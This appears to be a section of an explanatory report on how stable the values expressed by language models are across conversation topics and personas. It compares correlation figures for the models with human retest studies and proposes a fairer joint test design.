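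A model that answers consistently does not necessarily resemble people. At a temperature of zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeated sorts correlated at 0.997, but the structure of its priorities matched the human one at only 0.065, where 1 would be a perfect match. GPT-5.1's sorts correlated at only 0.473, yet its match of 0.372 was the highest. Two Qwen3 models produced the same sort every time, and the researchers couldn't calculate a structure for them.

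The method explains part of this contrast. The human structure comes from differences between 35 people, but a model's structure comes from differences between its own repeated answers. When a model answers more consistently, there is less variation to analyse and the result depends more on chance.

A simpler comparison avoids that problem. Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average ranking with the three main viewpoints they had found among the participants. Each model's highest correlation was still low, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. The models may have unusual priorities, but ranking 140 statements in one reply is also difficult, and a model that loses track of the statements could produce a partly arbitrary order. When the researchers reworded the instructions for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its average rankings under the two wordings was only 0.10 at a temperature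 of zero and 0.30 at the higher temperature.

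## Can a change of topic be compared with years of human life?

Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared models that had just talked about chess or a poem with people who had grown eight years older. They give two reasons why this comparison should favour the models. Years of development are a much more drastic change than a new topic, and people aged 10 or 20 are still developing, whereas the models played well-established figures such as Gandalf and Nelson Mandela. A model that still scores below people therefore has "sub-human" stability, but one that scores above them may only have had an easier test.

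If a change of topic is an easier test of stability than years of human life, Mixtral's correlation of 0.43 with the Tolkien characters is evidence of low stability, but the 0.81 of the best models on the later leaderboard doesn't show that they are as stable as people. This reasoning also assumes that no other important difference between the two tests favours the people.

The comparison also depends on the human sample. Mixtral's 0.50 with famous people is below the Italians' 0.66 over eight years but above the Dutch panel's 0.44 over twelve, although the Dutch figure comes from a different questionnaire.

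### What the correlation is made of

A character's score on one value after one conversation has five parts:

score = overall average + persona + topic + interaction + error

Gandalf's score for tradition after a game of chess, for example, has four parts. The persona part is how far his score usually lies above or below the other characters' scores. The topic part is how much chess raises or lowers everyone's score, and the interaction is any extra effect chess has on Gandalf. The error is the effect of everything else, such as the order of the answer options.

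Suppose we rank the characters on tradition after chess and again after a poem. The overall average and the topic part are the same for every character in a ranking, so they can't affect who stands above whom. Only the persona part carries over from one ranking to the other. If the parts are independent, the expected correlation is

*r* = *V*(persona) / (*V*(persona) + *V*(interaction) + *V*(error))

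where *V* is the variance of each part. This is the earlier formula, *r* = *S*² / (*S*² + *N*²), with *N*² split into interaction and error. The variance of the topic part has dropped out, which is why a model's average scores can move a long way between topics without changing the order of its characters.

| Persona variance | Interaction and error variance | Topics | Expected correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
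| 1 | 0.5 | The same for every character | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | The same for every character | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Different for each character, with a variance of 1 | 0.40 |

The correlation rises when the characters differ more from one another, even if each is exactly as unsteady as before. Doubling the standard deviation between personas, which quadruples the variance, raises the correlation from 0.67 to 0.89. A set of characters ranging from Frodo to Sauron can therefore produce a higher correlation than a group of ordinary young adults. At a correlation of 0.81, the persona variance is 4.3 times the variance from interaction and error. If the lasting differences between the characters were about two-thirds as large, the same model's correlation would be 0.66.

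The third row shows another advantage that the models had in 2024. All the characters talked about the same topic, but the young Italians had different experiences over the eight years. One may have had a child while another lost a job, and the different effects of such events lower the human correlation. The leaderboard removed most of this advantage by giving the characters different topics.

However, only differences in the model's answers count, so a model that makes every character kind and helpful has a small persona variance, even though Sauron is evil in Tolkien's books. Two models could both score 0.5, one because it plays all its characters alike and hardly reacts to the topic, the other because it plays them very differently and reacts strongly to the topic. The correlation is the same for both models, but the separate variances could show the difference.

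Some of the characters are also less well established than the argument assumes. The cast includes Gollum and Sméagol as two characters, although they are two sides of the same creature. It also includes Saruman, who turns from ally to traitor, and the giant spider Shelob, whose views on tradition are unclear. Malcolm X, one of the real people, changed his outlook a great deal during his life. The instruction for Marilyn Monroe gives only her dates, nationality and occupations, and a similar line about Malcolm X wouldn't specify which year of his life the model should play.

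### People retested within weeks

Comparing the models with people who retook the questionnaire after a few weeks, rather than years, removes much of the models' advantage. Schwartz's chapter for the European Social Survey (2023) gives the correlation for each value in the two student retests mentioned earlier.

| Value | Israel, two weeks | Germany, six weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | 0.88 | 0.70 |
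| Conformity | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Power | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Hedonism | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Universalism | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Achievement | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Benevolence | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Tradition | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Stimulation | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Self-direction | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The best models on the leaderboard scored the same as the Israeli students' average over two weeks, so the models' lead over the Italians disappears when they are compared with people measured over a short interval. Mixtral's 0.43 is well below both human averages, and the two-week comparison makes the case against the older models stronger than the eight-year comparison did.

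Results from other retests vary widely. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, by Bardi, Lee and colleagues, cites correlations of around 0.90 over a month in groups with no particular changes in their lives. In the paper's own three samples of school pupils and university students, correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 over periods of three months to a year. The largest sample, 811 pupils, took the PVQ-40 twice, nine months apart, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.68. Pupils in the middle of adolescence are probably less settled than adults, so this range may understate how stable adults' values are.

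### Correcting for measurement error

To estimate what a correlation would be without measurement error, psychologists divide it by the reliability of the scores, the share of their variance that isn't error:

corrected *r* = observed *r* / √(first reliability × second reliability)

If the observed correlation is 0.60 and the reliability is 0.70 at both measurements, the corrected correlation is 0.60/0.70 = 0.86, so most of the apparent change was measurement error. Among the long-term human studies, Damian and colleagues report both corrected and uncorrected correlations. The retest correlations of Bardi and colleagues are uncorrected, as are the models' coefficients.

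The result depends heavily on how one measures reliability. One common measure, Cronbach's alpha, is based on how closely a person's answers to items on the same value agree in a single sitting. It was only 0.37 for tradition among Israeli students. Correcting the two-week correlation for tradition with that figure gives 0.81/0.37 = 2.19, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. Schwartz explains the low alpha by noting that the items deliberately cover different aspects of a value. The power items, for example, cover both wealth and authority, and someone who wants one without the other isn't making a mistake.

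Retests after a few weeks are a better guide, if we assume that few people's values change in that time. Dividing the Italians' 0.66 by the two-week average gives 0.81, and by the six-week average, 0.90. By this estimate, the young adults' real order changed fairly little in eight years. The corrected figures are rough, because the students in the retests came from other countries.

The models' figures also need correcting, because the arbitrary order of the answer options can affect a model's scores even if it always gives its most likely answer. One could estimate this effect by correlating the characters' scores under two different orders after the same conversation. If that correlation were 0.60, Mixtral's 0.43 would become 0.72 after correction. Correcting only the human figures would widen the gap between people and models, while correcting only the models' figures could close it.

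### Eight years or ten minutes?

The argument depends on the assumption that eight years disturb people's values more than a new topic should disturb a model's. Bardi and colleagues tested part of this idea with 135 Australians aged 18 to 67, who answered a values questionnaire twice, about two years apart. The second time, they also marked which of 33 life events had happened to them since the first survey. Each event had a score for how disruptive it usually is, from 20 for a change of school to 100 for the death of a spouse.

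People with more points had changed their values more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so life events explained about 6% of the differences in how much people changed. Errors in the questionnaire probably make this figure too low. Age was less closely related to change, with a correlation of −0.15. In the half of the sample with fewer disruptive events, the two-year correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.68 across the values, compared with 0.26 to 0.58 in the whole sample. Drastic events seem to change values, but much of the change over two years happens without them.

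It is also unclear how large a change of topic is for a model. A chat about chess adds little to what an adult already remembers. When a model plays Gandalf, the persona instruction is a single sentence and the chat may make up most of the context, so replacing the chat is a large change to the model's input, even if it seems trivial to the user. The human standard still makes sense for someone who wants the same values from a chatbot after every topic.

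Long-term studies of people also provide little evidence about changes of context, because they measure people at different times but usually in much the same setting. *Revisiting the Trans-situationality of Values in Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire* points out that the questionnaire's design assumes a person has the same priorities at work, at school and at home, and that some cross-cultural research casts doubt on this assumption.

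A short conversation can shift people's priorities too. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, a person has to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner is happy. After each piece of advice, participants answered a different third of a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

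Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 of the participants discussed the dilemma with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people think, but not to recommend a decision or argue for any values. The other 50 participants read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

The main outcome was personal focus, the average of openness to change and self-enhancement minus the average of conservation and self-transcendence, weighted by the number of items. These are the increases relative to the people who only read the summary:

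| Conversation partner | Increase in personal focus (points) | *d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

After the third dilemma, which everyone answered without AI, the three conversation groups differed little from the reading group (between −0.06 and 0.08). Most of the narrowing occurred because personal focus fell again in the conversation groups, but close to a third came from a further rise in the reading group.

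The Italians' scores on the ten values changed by an average *d* of 0.23 in eight years, and by 0.53 for the value that changed most. Both studies measure *d* against the spread between people, so a ten-minute conversation changed the group's average about as much as years of early adulthood did. The comparison isn't exact, because personal focus combines many values and the dilemmas were much more relevant to personal focus than chess would be. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may come from the extra time spent on the problem.

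The human shift isn't tiny compared with GPT-3.5's either. Self-enhancement, the group of values that accounted for most of the effect, rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points on the six-point scale. GPT-3.5's scores moved by very roughly 0.65 points on average between topics, if we convert its average *d* of 1.4 as before. But that figure is an average over ten values, whereas self-enhancement was the human group that moved most.

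Rahman and colleagues distinguish between a person's lasting ranking of values, which changes slowly over years, and the values that are active during a particular judgment. A change of topic seems more like a shift in active values, because its effect on a model ends when a new conversation begins. On this view, people retested right after a conversation are a better comparison for the models than people retested years later.

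Some shifts in human values last longer than an hour. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments designed to change people's values, which found small to medium effects. They also cite a 30-minute exercise on benevolence whose effects were still detectable four weeks later.

A chat unrelated to values would be the closest match for a game of chess. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that included such chats, with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. The participants rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a scale of immorality from 1 to 9. A chatbot then tried to lower high ratings and raise low ones for four of the acts. For the other four, a different chatbot discussed only subjects unrelated to morality.

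| Ratings | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High ratings that the chatbot tried to lower | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Low ratings that the chatbot tried to raise | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Acts with a neutral conversation | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The average rating barely moved after a neutral conversation, and the change two weeks later wasn't statistically significant either. This suggests that people's moral judgments don't depend much on the topic of an unrelated chat. But an average can stay the same while some people's ratings rise and others' fall, and a rating of one act measures something narrower than a value such as tradition.

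The persuasion results are harder to interpret because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate the same thing again, which is also the direction the chatbot pushed. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this because they combine high and low ratings, whose movements would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation for the results.

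### Who is the person?

A study of models could treat a persona, a whole model or a single conversation as the equivalent of one human respondent, and the choice affects what the coefficient means.

If each persona counts as a person, rank-order stability measures how well a model keeps its roles apart. If an actor played Frodo and Sauron less distinctly after a game of chess, we would say that her performance had slipped, not that her own values had changed. The young Italians answered as themselves, so their 0.66 is not a benchmark for acting. A closer benchmark would come from people who know Tolkien well and fill in the questionnaire for all 60 characters after different conversations, and they might not reach 0.81.

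If each model counts as a person, rank-order stability measures how well the models keep their order when the topic changes, such as whether Claude scores higher on tradition than Qwen after every topic. The 31 models on the leaderboard would be enough for a rough estimate, but it would depend on which models were included, just as the characters' coefficient depends on which characters are included.

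A single conversation is in some ways the most like a life, because it has a beginning and each reply depends on what came before. But the main coefficient compares separate conversations that start from the same instruction. Imagine that every Italian in the study had been copied at 20, and that the two copies had lived apart until 28. If each copy's scores correlated at 0.66 with the original's scores at 20, and the copies changed independently, their scores would correlate with each other at only

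0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44

This is almost exactly Mixtral's result with the Tolkien characters. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that comparing two conversations can be a harder test than comparing one person's earlier and later scores. That would put the models at a disadvantage, so the argument from the head start would no longer be conclusive.

The size of the disadvantage depends on whether conversations pull the characters away from a common starting point, and this is unclear from the results of Mixtral's longer conversations. Comparing each later order with the starting order would avoid the problem.

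The models may also have been at a disadvantage because they answered each item separately. People can remember their earlier answers in a questionnaire, and the largest models in PERSIST were more consistent when they could see theirs.

### A fairer test

A fairer study would give people and models the same conversations and the same questionnaire. It could begin by asking 200 adults to each write a page about their lives and what matters to them. A model would then play each adult, using that person's page as its persona instruction. The personas would come from an ordinary population instead of heroes and villains, and the researchers could check whether the model's answers differed as much between personas as the adults' answers did.

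Each adult would come to three sessions, a few days apart, and chat with the same chatbot before answering the questionnaire. Half would talk about chess twice and a poem once, and the other half would do the opposite, with the sessions in random order. The model would take each adult's place in the same conversations, starting afresh each time. To keep people from repeating remembered answers, each session could use a different one of Rahman and colleagues' three sets of 19 portraits. When 100 adults answered all three sets in one session, their scores on the four higher-order groups of values correlated at an average of 0.79 between sets.

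The repeated topic would separate the effect of the topic from error:

stability across topics = correlation between different topics / correlation for the same topic

Here are some invented results:

| | Same topic twice | Different topics | Stability across topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The two models have the same correlation between topics, but for different reasons. Model A answers reliably, but its answers depend strongly on the topic, while model B answers unreliably on every topic. Only model A's result would support the claim that changing the topic changes the values a model expresses.

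With 200 people and 200 personas, the study could just about distinguish a correlation of 0.70 from one of 0.80 on a single value. Averaging over several values would make the comparison more precise.

The model should also answer without a persona, so that the researchers can compare the stability of its own ranking of values with that of each adult's ranking. Because most people rank the values similarly, the researchers should repeat the comparison after subtracting the average human profile from the model's profile and each adult's.

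The conversations should include dilemmas as well as chess, since people's priorities may shift after one kind of conversation but not the other. To study change over years, the researchers could retest the adults later and compare them with later versions of the model, whose weights would also have changed.
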